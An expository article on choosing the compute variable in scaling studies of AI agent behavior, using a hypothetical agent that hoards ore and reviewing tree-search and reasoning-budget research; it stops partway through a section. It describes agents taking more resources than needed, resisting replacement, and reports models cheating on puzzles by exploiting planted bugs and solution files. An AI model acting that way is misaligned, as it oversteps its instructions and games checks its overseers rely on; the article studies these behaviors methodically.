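# Choosing the compute variable in scaling studies of agent behavior

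## What a compute variable is and why the choice matters

A scaling study of agent behavior measures how an AI agent's behavior changes as the agent gets more computation, or *compute*. Researchers pick a possible behavior, such as taking resources the agent does not need, exploiting a loophole in its instructions or resisting replacement by another system. They record how often or how strongly the agent does this at several levels of compute, plot the results and fit a curve. The plot shows the *behavior measure* on the vertical axis and the *compute variable* on the horizontal axis. Researchers have to choose a compute variable because computation contributes to an agent's work in quite different ways.

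The method comes from research on *scaling laws*, which relate the resources that go into a model to how well it performs. In the classical laws, which concern training, a language model's error on unseen text falls approximately as a power law in model size, amount of training data and computing budget, according to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Researchers now also use the term for any relation between resources and performance, whatever its mathematical form. More compute of almost any kind tends to improve performance, so the choice among kinds is largely a matter of cost. But researchers can't assume that more compute improves an agent's behavior, since one kind may make the agent greedier while another makes it more restrained.

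### Agents and their training

An *agent* is a system that acts, observes the effects and adapts to them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes its behavior with a *policy*, a function that takes the current situation and returns an action. In most current agents, the policy is mainly a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use.

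Language models are neural networks that read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Pretraining* adjusts the network's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a large body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts, a reward signal scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to write code, solve science problems and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. A study that varies only pretraining therefore leaves out a stage that shapes much of an assistant's behavior.

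The usual unit for compute is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Researchers use it here to count the total arithmetic performed, not to measure speed.

### Reading the chart

People tend to read a scaling chart as a dose-response curve, with compute as the dose and the measured behavior as the response. The analogy holds only if the experimenter sets the amount of compute and nothing else that affects the behavior changes with it. Many of the problems with compute variables come from charts that look like dose-response curves but meet neither condition.

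For an example of the shape, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves against the logarithm of training compute, and uses an S-shaped curve with three parameters. For a behavior measure *y* that starts near zero, a curve of this family is

y = A / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is compute, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which it reaches half the ceiling, and B controls how steeply it climbs. Suppose an agent's rate of needless resource-taking follows this curve with A = 80%, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 units. The rate is 7% at 100 units, 40% at 1,000, 73% at 10,000 and 79% at 100,000. Someone who tests only the range from 100 to 1,000 sees a strong effect. Someone who tests only from 10,000 to 100,000 sees almost none, with the same agent and the same compute variable.

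The horizontal axis in such charts is nearly always logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiplications. This lets a chart cover several orders of magnitude, but it also makes the trend look stronger than it is. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) explains that, for capability, a straight line on these axes means each further gain of the same size requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The same arithmetic applies to behavior. If needless taking rises by five percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, moving from 10% to 30% requires 10,000 times the compute. Whether that is reassuring depends on how cheaply someone can obtain that much more compute.

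The same essay gives an example of a chart that mixes two compute variables. OpenAI's o3 model scored far above its predecessor o1 on a set of visual puzzles, and many readers credited the new model. But o3 at its high setting used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as o1 at its low setting, and the two models never ran at the same cost. The new model looked better for its cost, but readers could not tell from the chart how much of the gain came from different weights and how much from more compute per puzzle. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for that benchmark, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret. The same problem arises when a chart plots a measure of behavior instead of puzzle scores.

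### Five compute variables

Five quantities commonly serve as the compute variable. *Simulations* are passes of a tree search down the tree of possible futures, each usually requiring one neural network evaluation. *Reasoning tokens* are the text a language model generates to think before it answers or acts. *Sampling breadth* is the number of independent outputs drawn from one model for the same decision or task. A *selection rule*, such as majority vote, then picks one action from these outputs. *Parameter count* is the number of learned weights in the network, and *training compute* is the total FLOP used to train those weights, including reinforcement learning.

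We can classify compute variables by whether raising them gives the agent different weights, and by the stage of the agent's training or use at which the extra computation happens.

| Compute variable | Weights | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | unchanged | within one decision |
| Reasoning tokens | unchanged | within one decision |
| Sampling breadth | unchanged | across repeated attempts |
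| Parameter count | different | before deployment |
| Training compute | different | before deployment |

The column on weights matters most for interpretation. If the weights are fixed, so are the network's stored knowledge and learned tendencies, and any change in behavior must come from how the agent uses them. If the weights differ, the experimenter is comparing two agents. The one trained with more compute may plan better, but it may also understand its instructions better, know more about its surroundings or have learned different habits from its rewards. A chart of behavior against parameter count combines the effects of all these differences.

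An agent's policy can change while its model's weights stay fixed. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this kind of agent as a language model plus a *harness*, the program that prompts the model and handles its answers. A harness that searches deeper or draws more samples can choose a different action in the same situation, which changes the policy of the whole agent. Statements such as "more compute changed the agent's goals" are therefore hard to assess until the speaker specifies whether the weights or the agent's policy changed.

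Reasoning and training overlap in some systems. Van Duijn and colleagues describe *reinforcement finetuning*, in which the reasoning a model produces while solving problems is used to adjust its weights. If an agent keeps learning this way, longer reasoning can change its later weights, so an experimenter who wants a fixed-weights result has to switch the learning off.

When compute is used also determines who pays for it and who controls it. Developers spread the cost of training over every later use, while simulations, reasoning tokens and samples cost money each time. Parameter count affects both kinds of spending, since developers set it before deployment but a larger network usually costs more to run at every step.

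### One agent, five questions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether more compute makes an agent more acquisitive. The agent is a language model in a harness that can also run a tree search over its moves. In a simulated mining town, it needs ten of the mine's fifty units of ore to build a bridge and is instructed to leave the rest for others. The researcher measures the share of episodes in which it takes more than ten.

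When the compute variable is the number of simulations, the study tests whether the same network takes more ore when it looks further ahead. With 50 simulations, the search may cover only the next few moves, when spare ore is useless, but with 5,000 it may reach positions where a rival has emptied the mine and hoarding scores well. If the network takes more ore as simulations increase, that would be evidence that planning uncovers the value of extra resources.

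Reasoning tokens could work in the same direction, since a longer chain of thought may also bring up the rival. But it may just as well return to the instruction about leaving ore for others, which a hasty answer overlooked, so the length of the text doesn't determine which happens.

With sampling breadth, the answer can depend almost entirely on the selection rule. Suppose an agent over-collects in 30% of single attempts. If it draws five independent plans and a majority vote decides between modest and greedy ones, the rate falls to about 16%. If a grader instead picks the plan with the largest haul, the rate rises to about 83%, with the same model and the same amount of compute.

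To vary parameter count, the experimenter trains several networks of different sizes. A larger network might hoard more because it predicts the rival better, or less because it interprets the instruction more accurately, and the chart shows only the net effect. To vary training compute, the experimenter could save copies of one network at several points during training. If the agent was rewarded for the amount of ore it collected, later copies may collect too much because the reward reinforced collecting, without predicting any shortage.

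A finding that "compute increased acquisitiveness" could be due to better foresight, a bad grader or a badly chosen reward, and each calls for a different remedy. Different compute variables also don't always show the same trend in practice. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) found that models' errors were less consistent when their reasoning naturally ran longer, but more consistent when they had larger reasoning budgets.

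### What the study is for

The right compute variable depends on what the researchers want to do with the curve, and at least three uses have different requirements.

One use of a compute variable is to test a theory about deliberation. Herbert Simon's idea of *bounded rationality*, from 1955, holds that real agents settle for acceptable options because time, memory and computation are limited. A later theory that builds on it, *resource rationality*, holds that an agent should keep thinking only while the expected benefit justifies the resources used. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) looked for this pattern in DeepSeek and Qwen models, using 3,000 puzzles in which two variables, out of as many as sixteen, determined an outcome. A model could test candidate pairs one at a time, or use the evidence to eliminate every pair that contradicted it. As the number of variables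 grew, the models shifted toward elimination. They shifted less on puzzles where the outcome depended on whether the two variables matched, in which a single observation ruled out little. The models' reasoning also grew longer as the puzzles got harder.

This is decent evidence that models adapt their methods to the task, though the paper acknowledges that longer reasoning might reflect the limits of the network's attention mechanism rather than a deliberate allocation of effort. It is much weaker evidence about what additional compute does, because the experimenters mainly varied the difficulty of the task, and the length of the reasoning changed as a result. They did include a condition in which models had to answer directly, and accuracy collapsed. Testing whether deliberation changes behavior would require keeping the weights and the task fixed while varying the number of simulations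 or the reasoning budget.

Forecasting how models will behave two years from now requires a variable that developers will keep increasing. This favors parameter count and training compute, probably together with the reasoning budgets that future models will run on. Mixing several causes is less of a problem here, provided that they keep growing together, but extrapolation is risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the link between scale and performance as having held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warns that such laws are empirical regularities that may fail beyond the observed range.

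Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict held-out text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later improvement. The chart plots error against release date, which combines the effects of more compute, better methods and better data, so we can't tell from the bend alone what caused it.

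Forecasts of behavior also depend on which training-side variable is on the axis. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes modeling the effort needed to hold a given risk at a fixed safety target as a N^α, where N may be parameter count, training compute or a capability score. If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, an exponent α below 1 means that scaling makes the risk easier to contain, and an exponent above 1 means that the effort needed outgrows the budget. The same measurements can give an exponent of 1.2 against parameter count and about 0.6 against training compute, because compute grows roughly as the square of parameter count when developers increase training data in proportion to model size. Which exponent is relevant depends on whether the safety budget will grow with model size or with training spending, and the measurements can't determine that.

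The remaining use is setting limits for a deployed model. The model is already trained, so an operator can't change its parameter count or past training compute, but can still cap simulations, reasoning tokens or samples. To inform those caps, a study should measure the model's behavior over the whole range of compute that users can reach, including the maximum. The caps also need to cover every way users can increase compute. If an operator restricts reasoning length but lets users rerun a task a hundred times and keep the result they like, the number of samples is still uncapped.

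Developers have also recently discussed limits at an earlier stage. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text, as a shared metric to inform safety standards. Under his proposal, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Loss is attractive because it tracks what pretraining achieved, regardless of how many FLOP were used. But Kaplan also points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could keep a model's pretraining loss the same, put far more compute into reinforcement learning and let the finished model reason ten times as long, and a limit on loss alone would not reflect either change.

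## Tree-search simulation counts

Raising the number of simulations lets the agent look further ahead, but it also changes which actions the search considers and how closely the final choice follows the action preferences the agent learned in training. These changes occur even though the weights stay fixed and the experimenter can set the count exactly, which makes the count look like the cleanest of the five compute variables.

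The usual algorithm is *Monte Carlo tree search*, in the form DeepMind developed for its game-playing programs. One of these, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Its neural network outputs a probability for each available move, called the *prior*, and a *value*, which estimates how well the game will turn out from the current position (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). A later program, MuZero, runs nearly the same search but predicts the effects of actions with a learned model, so it doesn't need the rules of the game.

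### One simulation, step by step

The search builds a tree with the current situation at its root and a branch for each action. For every action *a* it stores the prior P(a), the number of visits n(a) and the average value Q(a) from those visits. A simulation has four steps.

1. Selection: starting at the root, the search follows the action with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it picks an action it has never tried there.
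2. Expansion: it adds the position that this action leads to as a new node in the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network computes a value for the new position and a prior for each action available there.
4. Backup: the search carries the value back along the path to the root. Every action on the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the average over all its visits, including the new one.

The score in the selection step is

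score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where N is the total number of visits to all actions at that position. Q favors actions that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with a high prior and few visits. The constant c sets the balance between the two. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use 1.25 for MuZero, plus a logarithmic term that barely matters in searches of a few hundred simulations. They give an untried action a Q of 0.

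After the last simulation, the agent converts the visit counts at the root into an action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

probability(a) = n(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b n(b)^(1/τ)

Here τ is the *temperature*. At τ = 1 the agent picks each action with probability proportional to its visit count, and as τ approaches zero it always picks the most visited one. During testing, agents often pick the most visited action.

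### A threshold without deeper planning

Suppose the agent in the mining town can take the ten units it needs or take more. Training has made restraint habitual, so the prior is 0.98 for taking ten and 0.02 for taking more. Every visit to taking ten returns a value of 0.5. Taking more starts with a Q of 0, and c is 1.25.

Until the search tries taking more, that option scores 0.025√N after N simulations, while taking ten scores 0.5 + 1.225√N / (1 + N). After 400 simulations the scores are 0.50 and 0.56. They cross at about 0.555 after 493 simulations, so a search with 500 simulations tries taking more, but one with 490 never does.

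If the network's value for taking more is 0.8 at every visit, all further simulations go to that option, at least up to 5,000.

| Simulations | Visits to taking more | Chance of taking more at τ = 1 | Most visited action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0 | 0% | take ten |
| 600 | 107 | 18% | take ten |
| 1,000 | 507 | 51% | take more |
| 5,000 | 4,507 | 90% | take more |

An agent that always picks the most visited action switches from complete restraint to constant over-collection at 987 simulations. Nothing deeper in the tree changed either value in this example, and the network would have returned 0.8 on the first simulation if the search had tried over-collection then. On a chart, however, the switch looks like the point where the agent began to plan far enough ahead to see the use of spare ore.

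The threshold also depends on settings unrelated to foresight. The search first tries taking more after 144 simulations if the prior for that action is 0.04, and after about 1,800 if it is 0.01. Doubling c to 2.5 lowers the threshold from 493 to 185.

The scale of the values can also change the threshold. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) uses a c of 2.5 because its values span a larger range. Suppose we move the mining agent from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of −1 to 1 and double c to match. Taking ten, formerly worth 0.5, is now worth 0. If the program still gives untried actions a Q of 0, taking more starts with the same value as taking ten, and the search tries it after 49 simulations. The threshold has fallen by a factor of ten, although the network and its preferences are the same.

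A jump in a behavior measure as simulations increase isn't good evidence of planning by itself. Researchers can log the simulation at which the search first tried the measured action, then repeat the test with a different exploration constant c and a different starting value for untried actions. If the jump moves with those settings, the search rule explains it better than foresight does.

### How simulations loosen the hold of the prior

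The prior also matters after the search has tried every action. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, proved that the shares of visits in an AlphaZero-style search approximately solve an optimization problem. The solution is the set of action probabilities *y* that maximizes

Σ_a y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (k + N)

where k is the number of available actions. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first part of the expression favors actions with high values, and the second penalizes any departure from the prior. Researchers call such a penalty *regularization*. Its weight λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times more simulations make the penalty about ten times weaker. In the mining example λ is 0.17 at 50 simulations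 and 0.018 at 5,000.

This makes it harder to treat simulation count as a dose. More simulations can improve the agent's estimates of what its actions lead to, but they also let the final choice move further from the prior, even if the estimates stay the same. Suppose the mining agent had both values, 0.8 and 0.5, from the start. Under the formula, the probability of taking more would then be 11% at 10 simulations, 60% at 100 and 87% at 1,000, even though the agent had learned nothing new.

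The effect on behavior depends on what training put into each output of the network. If restraint is mostly in the prior and the values mostly reflect collected ore, more simulations will make the agent greedier almost automatically. If the prior favors greedy actions and the values are lower for hoarding, more simulations will make the agent more restrained. An experimenter could try to separate the effect of better estimates from that of the weaker penalty by raising c along with the simulation count to keep λ constant. In the mining example, c would have to rise from 1.25 at 50 simulations to about 12 at 5,000. This isn't a perfect control, because a larger c also spreads the search over more actions.

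The approximation is worst when the simulation count is low. Visit shares are ratios of whole numbers, a promising discovery may need many more visits before it affects those shares, and the search tries some actions only when the budget is large. Grill and colleagues therefore built a variant that uses the exact solution for searching, acting and learning. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, it clearly beat their scaled-down MuZero at 5 simulations per move, but the two scored about the same at 24 or more. On a task with a simulated running robot, MuZero's score depended heavily on the simulation count, while the variant did well at every count they tried. So some of the benefit usually credited to extra search at low counts seems to come from how the algorithm uses its visits. However, these comparisons don't isolate test-time search, because the simulation count also applied during training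 and so affected the weights.

### The Hex experiments

The most systematic measurements of search size against training come from the board game Hex, in which two players place tokens to connect their own sides of the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single layer with one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had each play 1,024 games against each of the others. He used the results to rate the snapshots on the Elo scale, which predicts the chance that one player beats another.

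All training used searches of 64 nodes, where each simulation adds about one node. Jones then varied the test-time search from 1 to 512 nodes for selected snapshots on the 9×9 board. Each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so the gain from doubling the search depended heavily on its starting size. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute, until the search was down to a single node. Epoch AI later refitted these data.

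The exchange rate between training and search applies to playing strength and does not necessarily hold for behavior. A lightly trained network with a long search may have the same Elo rating as a heavily trained network with a short one, but the heavily trained agent's choices stay much closer to its prior. If the restraint comes from the prior, the two agents could treat the ore quite differently.

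Jones's nodes are also hard to compare with simulations elsewhere. Jones adapted the exact search method from Grill and colleagues, found that it needed far fewer nodes, and got the best results with a c of about 1/16. Counts from different search algorithms are even less comparable. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and the conventional program Stockfish about 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games.

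### Testing with a different search than in training

Jones trained agents with 64-node searches and tested them with searches of up to 512 nodes, as well as much smaller ones. The network's outputs depend on the size of the training search. Its prior is trained to match the visit shares of a 64-node search, and its value is trained to predict the results of games between players who search 64 nodes. A 512-node search therefore still relies on values that describe games between weaker players.

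The low end of the axis is also misleading, because it doesn't show an agent unaffected by planning. An agent with a single simulation follows its prior, which was trained on the results of millions of earlier searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari video games well with one simulation, and suggested that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. If planning during training made hoarding rewarding, the agent may hoard even with one simulation, and the chart will be flat.

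The effect of searching more than in training varies a lot by task. In Go, MuZero trained with 800 simulations per move, and its play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer. In Atari, it trained with 50 simulations, improved until about 100, then leveled off and declined slightly at much larger counts. Schrittwieser and colleagues attribute the difference to a less accurate learned model in Atari.

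In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained MuZero agents on a range of games and control tasks, most of them with 10 to 50 simulations, and then tested them with as many as 625. Agents with their normal search scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents with no search. At 625 simulations, however, the median reward was 4.7 points lower than with the normal search. With more simulations, performance improved slightly on two tasks and worsened on a simplified version of Pac-Man.

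Retraining the agent at each simulation count would remove the mismatch, but then each point would have different weights. Hamrick and colleagues also varied the training count and found that it strongly affected the network in every environment. A workable compromise is to train two or three networks with different simulation counts and test each over the whole range. If a change in behavior appears at the same multiple of each network's training count, the mismatch is a likely cause.

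### Errors in the value network

Tree search depends on value estimates, which are least reliable for actions that the agent rarely took in training. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by replacing Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the prior. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has five actions, so five steps of this search evaluate each action once. When the agent then took the action with the highest value, it did far worse than when it followed its prior without search. The same drop in performance occurred when the search used a perfect simulator of the game, so errors in the learned model can't explain it. The researchers attribute it to the large value errors that actions with a low prior tend to have.

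An agent that has learned restraint rarely takes more resources than it needs, so its network has seen few episodes with over-collection. The network's estimate of 0.8 for taking more in the mining example may therefore be wrong. More simulations make the search more likely to find an overestimated action, and the resulting behavior would appear on a chart as acquisitiveness. Further visits can correct the estimate if they reach positions that the network evaluates accurately, but whether they do depends on the task.

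Replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator helps separate the sources of error, because any remaining decline must come from the value or the prior. Hamrick and colleagues ran this test on agents in unfamiliar mazes. With the learned model, performance dropped beyond 125 simulations. With the simulator, it held up to much higher counts, but reward had begun to decline by 3,125.

### Depth, breadth and other settings

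Simulation count is a poor measure of how far ahead an agent looks. If every position has 30 possible actions, a search that explores them evenly needs 930 simulations to cover two moves, while a search with a very confident prior could use the same 930 to follow a single line hundreds of moves long. Hamrick and colleagues varied maximum depth separately from the number of simulations during training and found that depth made little difference in most environments. Even in Go and Sokoban, training with search limited to two steps produced a reasonably strong prior. Showing that foresight changed an agent's behavior therefore requires measuring depth, or limiting it while keeping the number of simulations fixed.

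Some programs also keep the branch below the chosen action for the next decision and discard the rest of the tree. If 300 of 400 simulations went through that action, the next search starts with about 300 visits, and another 400 bring the total to about 700. An agent with a nominal budget of 400 would then cross the threshold of 493 in the mining example, but only after decisions where its search was fairly concentrated on the chosen action. An experimenter can clear the tree before each decision or report the total visits at the root.

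During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the prior so that it explores unusual moves, and scales the noise to the typical number of legal moves in the game. If someone leaves the noise on during testing, the prior for taking more might be 0.04 in one episode and 0.01 in the next, so the threshold could range from 144 to about 1,800 simulations. Averaging over many episodes would then make a sharp jump look like a smooth slope.

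Temperature can change the behavior measure even when the search stays the same. With 600 simulations, the mining agent takes more ore 18% of the time at τ = 1, 4.5% at τ = 0.5 and 0.2% at τ = 0.25. Schrittwieser and colleagues used these three temperatures at successive stages of training on Atari. Behavior data from training episodes would therefore show restraint increasing as the temperature fell, even if the visit counts stayed the same.

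### When deeper search decides worse

More search can also make an agent's decisions worse on average, an effect called *look-ahead pathology*. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s, when deeper minimax searches led to worse moves in artificial board games. Minimax search assumes that both players always choose their best move.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, looked for the same effect in UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search whose exploration bonus doesn't use a prior. They generated artificial two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss under perfect play. The *critical rate* parameter sets how often a move other than the designated best one turns a winning position into a losing one. For each combination of settings, they created 500 games, ran UCT for 10 to 100,000 iterations and counted how often it chose a correct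 first move.

When the critical rate was 1, so that every inferior move was a blunder, accuracy fell with more search regardless of the other settings. At 0.9 the decline was clearest in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

The cause is that UCT scores a move by the average value of all the positions it has visited below that move. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. One move after the right choice, all positions are wins for the searching player, while one move after the wrong choice, half are. Two moves later the shares are 75% and 62.5%, and two moves after that they are 69% and 66%. As an evenly spread search goes deeper, more of the positions it averages come from depths where the two shares are nearly equal. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that, with a large enough exploration constant,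 this happens even if the search evaluates every position perfectly.

It's unclear how often this affects agents like AlphaZero. These agents use a prior that concentrates the search on a few plausible moves, which should help, but Nguyen and Ramanujan left real applications to future work. They found that 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, so the risky conditions aren't rare. They recommend plotting performance against search size before relying on a search in a new domain.

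The same plot helps distinguish bad decisions from acquisitive ones. If the mining agent takes more ore at 10,000 simulations but earns less reward, it is probably choosing badly by its own standard. If its reward rises with the extra ore, acquisitiveness is a more plausible explanation.

Pathology also affects the choice of curve, because a three-parameter S-shaped curve can only go in one direction and will hide a decline at high counts. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose a formula that can rise and then fall, because it joins several power-law segments at smooth or sharp breaks. They point out that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit doesn't show whether foresight, the prior or a value error caused the bend.

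Jones rated playing strength, Nguyen and Ramanujan counted correct moves, and the MuZero studies recorded game scores, rewards or ratings. These experiments show how simulation count can change an agent's choices, but none measured acquisitive behavior, so they offer no direct evidence on whether agents take more resources than they need when they search more.

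## Reasoning-token budgets

An experimenter can set the number of simulations in a tree search, but usually can't fix the amount of reasoning a language model does. The model normally ends its own reasoning, although the experimenter can cut it off or ask for more. "The amount of reasoning" can therefore mean three things. The *assigned budget* is the token limit or effort level that the experimenter sets. The *realized length* is the number of reasoning tokens the model generates. *Natural variation in length* is the difference in realized length between runs of the same task under the same assigned budget. The same agent can look greedier on one of these scales and more restrained on another.

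### Ways to impose a budget

The most direct control is a token cap. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models enforce one by interrupting the reasoning at the limit. A cap doesn't affect runs that would have ended earlier. In longer runs, the model must answer from unfinished reasoning, so it matters which considerations come up first. If the mining agent usually thinks of the rival early and returns to its instructions later, a tight cap will make it greedier by cutting off the reasoning about its instructions.

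Most commercial models now offer effort levels instead. According to OpenAI's documentation, the setting guides how much the model thinks, and the levels vary by model and can run from "none" to "max". Anthropic distinguishes effort from a token budget, which limits only reasoning tokens. Effort affects everything the model generates, including its answers and its *tool calls* (requests to run a program or fetch a file). At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to combine several operations into one. Varying the effort level in an experiment therefore changes how much the agent does as well as how long it thinks.

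Experimenters can't always choose between fixed token budgets and effort levels. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reject fixed budgets and accept only effort levels, according to the AWS documentation page *Adaptive thinking*. They also reject requests to turn reasoning off, so a chart for these models has no point at zero reasoning.

Developers build effort levels in different ways. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and distilled them into DeepSeek-V4. Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token. The weights don't change when a user switches levels, but training may have taught the model to behave differently at each level. A change in behavior between "low" and "high" could come from that training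 as well as from the extra reasoning tokens, and "high" isn't the same treatment across models.

Experimenters can also ask for longer reasoning in the prompt, or force it. In forced continuation, the harness removes the model's end-of-reasoning marker and appends a word such as "Wait". This sets a minimum length, but it also adds a word the model didn't generate. "Wait" suggests that something is wrong, so a mining agent that had settled on ten units may switch to another number because of the word itself. Repeating the experiment with a neutral phrase would test for this effect.

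### What the experimenter controls

The experimenter controls only the assigned budget, not how many reasoning tokens the agent uses. If every task runs at every budget, or if budgets are assigned to runs at random, the runs at different budgets don't differ systematically in anything else, so a difference in behavior is an effect of assigning the budget. Medical trials rely on the same logic. Researchers choose which patients get a prescription but not how many pills each patient takes, so they compare patients by prescription.

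Attributing the change to the reasoning tokens themselves also requires assuming that the budget affects behavior only through reasoning length. A prompt that urges the model to think harder may violate this assumption, because the wording can change how the model approaches the task.

The slope also depends on whether compute is measured as assigned budget or realized length. Suppose raising the assigned budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens increases the mean realized length from 1,500 to 4,500, while the share of episodes with over-collection rises from 10% to 13%. The slope is then one percentage point per doubling of the budget, but 1.9 points per doubling of realized length. Both figures are correct, but someone setting a limit for users needs the first.

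Natural variation in reasoning length between runs supports much weaker conclusions, even when the task and budget stay the same. In some runs the mining agent may notice the rival early, and so both reason longer and take more ore. In others it may decide to take fifteen units and then write several paragraphs justifying it. In both cases the agent would take more ore in longer runs, but a larger budget wouldn't necessarily make it take more.

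### The difficulty confound

Comparisons between different tasks are worse still. Suppose easy tasks take 1,000 reasoning tokens and the agent behaves acquisitively in 5% of them, while hard tasks take 10,000 tokens and the rate is 25%. In a chart that pools all the episodes, acquisitive behavior rises fivefold as reasoning grows tenfold. But the rate for easy tasks and the rate for hard tasks could each be the same at every assigned budget, in which case the difficulty of the tasks would explain the whole rise.

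The pooled chart can even show a trend in the wrong direction. In the following example, a larger budget doubles reasoning length and makes the agent more restrained on both kinds of task.

| Tasks | Assigned budget | Realized length | Acquisitive episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | small | 1,000 | 5% |
| Easy | large | 2,000 | 4% |
| Hard | small | 10,000 | 25% |
| Hard | large | 20,000 | 20% |

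The rate of the behavior still rises steeply overall when plotted against realized length. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, a comparison by assigned budget correctly shows a fall from 15% to 12%.

Discarding unfinished episodes can confound token budget with task difficulty, even if every task ran at both budgets. If a 2,000-token cap prevents the agent from finishing any hard task and the researcher drops those runs, only easy tasks remain at that budget. A rate of 5% there and 15% at a budget that lets every task finish would then come from different sets of tasks.

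*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that difficulty affects cheating. Five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle with access to a simulated file system. The researchers had planted a bug in the game's code and a file containing the solution, so a program could detect when a model used either. They made the games harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the tiles more. For most combinations of model and game, cheating increased at each step up in difficulty. Each combination had only ten games per difficulty level, so the individual rates are rough and the pattern across models and games is more convincing than any single rate. A model may also sometimes open the solution file while exploring the file system, without trying to cheat.

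Roth and colleagues varied task difficulty, not reasoning length, but there is also good evidence that models reason longer on harder tasks. In the puzzles of Hu and colleagues, for instance, models reasoned longer as the number of variables grew. Difficulty is therefore a confound, and a plot of cheating against tokens in ordinary agent runs should slope upward even if reasoning has no effect on cheating.

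Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that language models now use far more compute per task than they used to, partly because they take on tasks that would also take a person longer. Greenblatt reserves the term *inference scaling* for cases where the AI's cost rises as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. If a model spends ten times as many tokens on a task that takes a person ten times as long, that fraction stays about the same, and the extra tokens reflect a larger task rather than inference scaling.

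The same adjustment helps with behavior. If the easy tasks take a person 10 minutes and the hard ones 100, the agent uses 100 tokens per minute of human work on both, so both sit at the same point on the horizontal axis. The gap between 5% and 25% then no longer looks like an effect of compute. Human time is only a rough measure of task size, as Greenblatt acknowledges, and the curves in the essay are invented for illustration. The adjustment is useful for existing data, but running the same tasks at several budgets is better.

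In a reply to the essay, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed to cost curves from the AI evaluator METR, which show that the length of task a model can complete initially grows faster than its spending. Greenblatt answered that those curves come from cutting agents off early, which probably understates what they could do if they aimed for a low budget. Behavior studies have the same problem. An agent that collects spare ore in its last few moves will look restrained in the first 2,000 tokens of every long run, but it might collect the ore sooner if told it had only 2,000 tokens.

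### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of assigned budgets and natural variation. The paper looks for tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer, and tests nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

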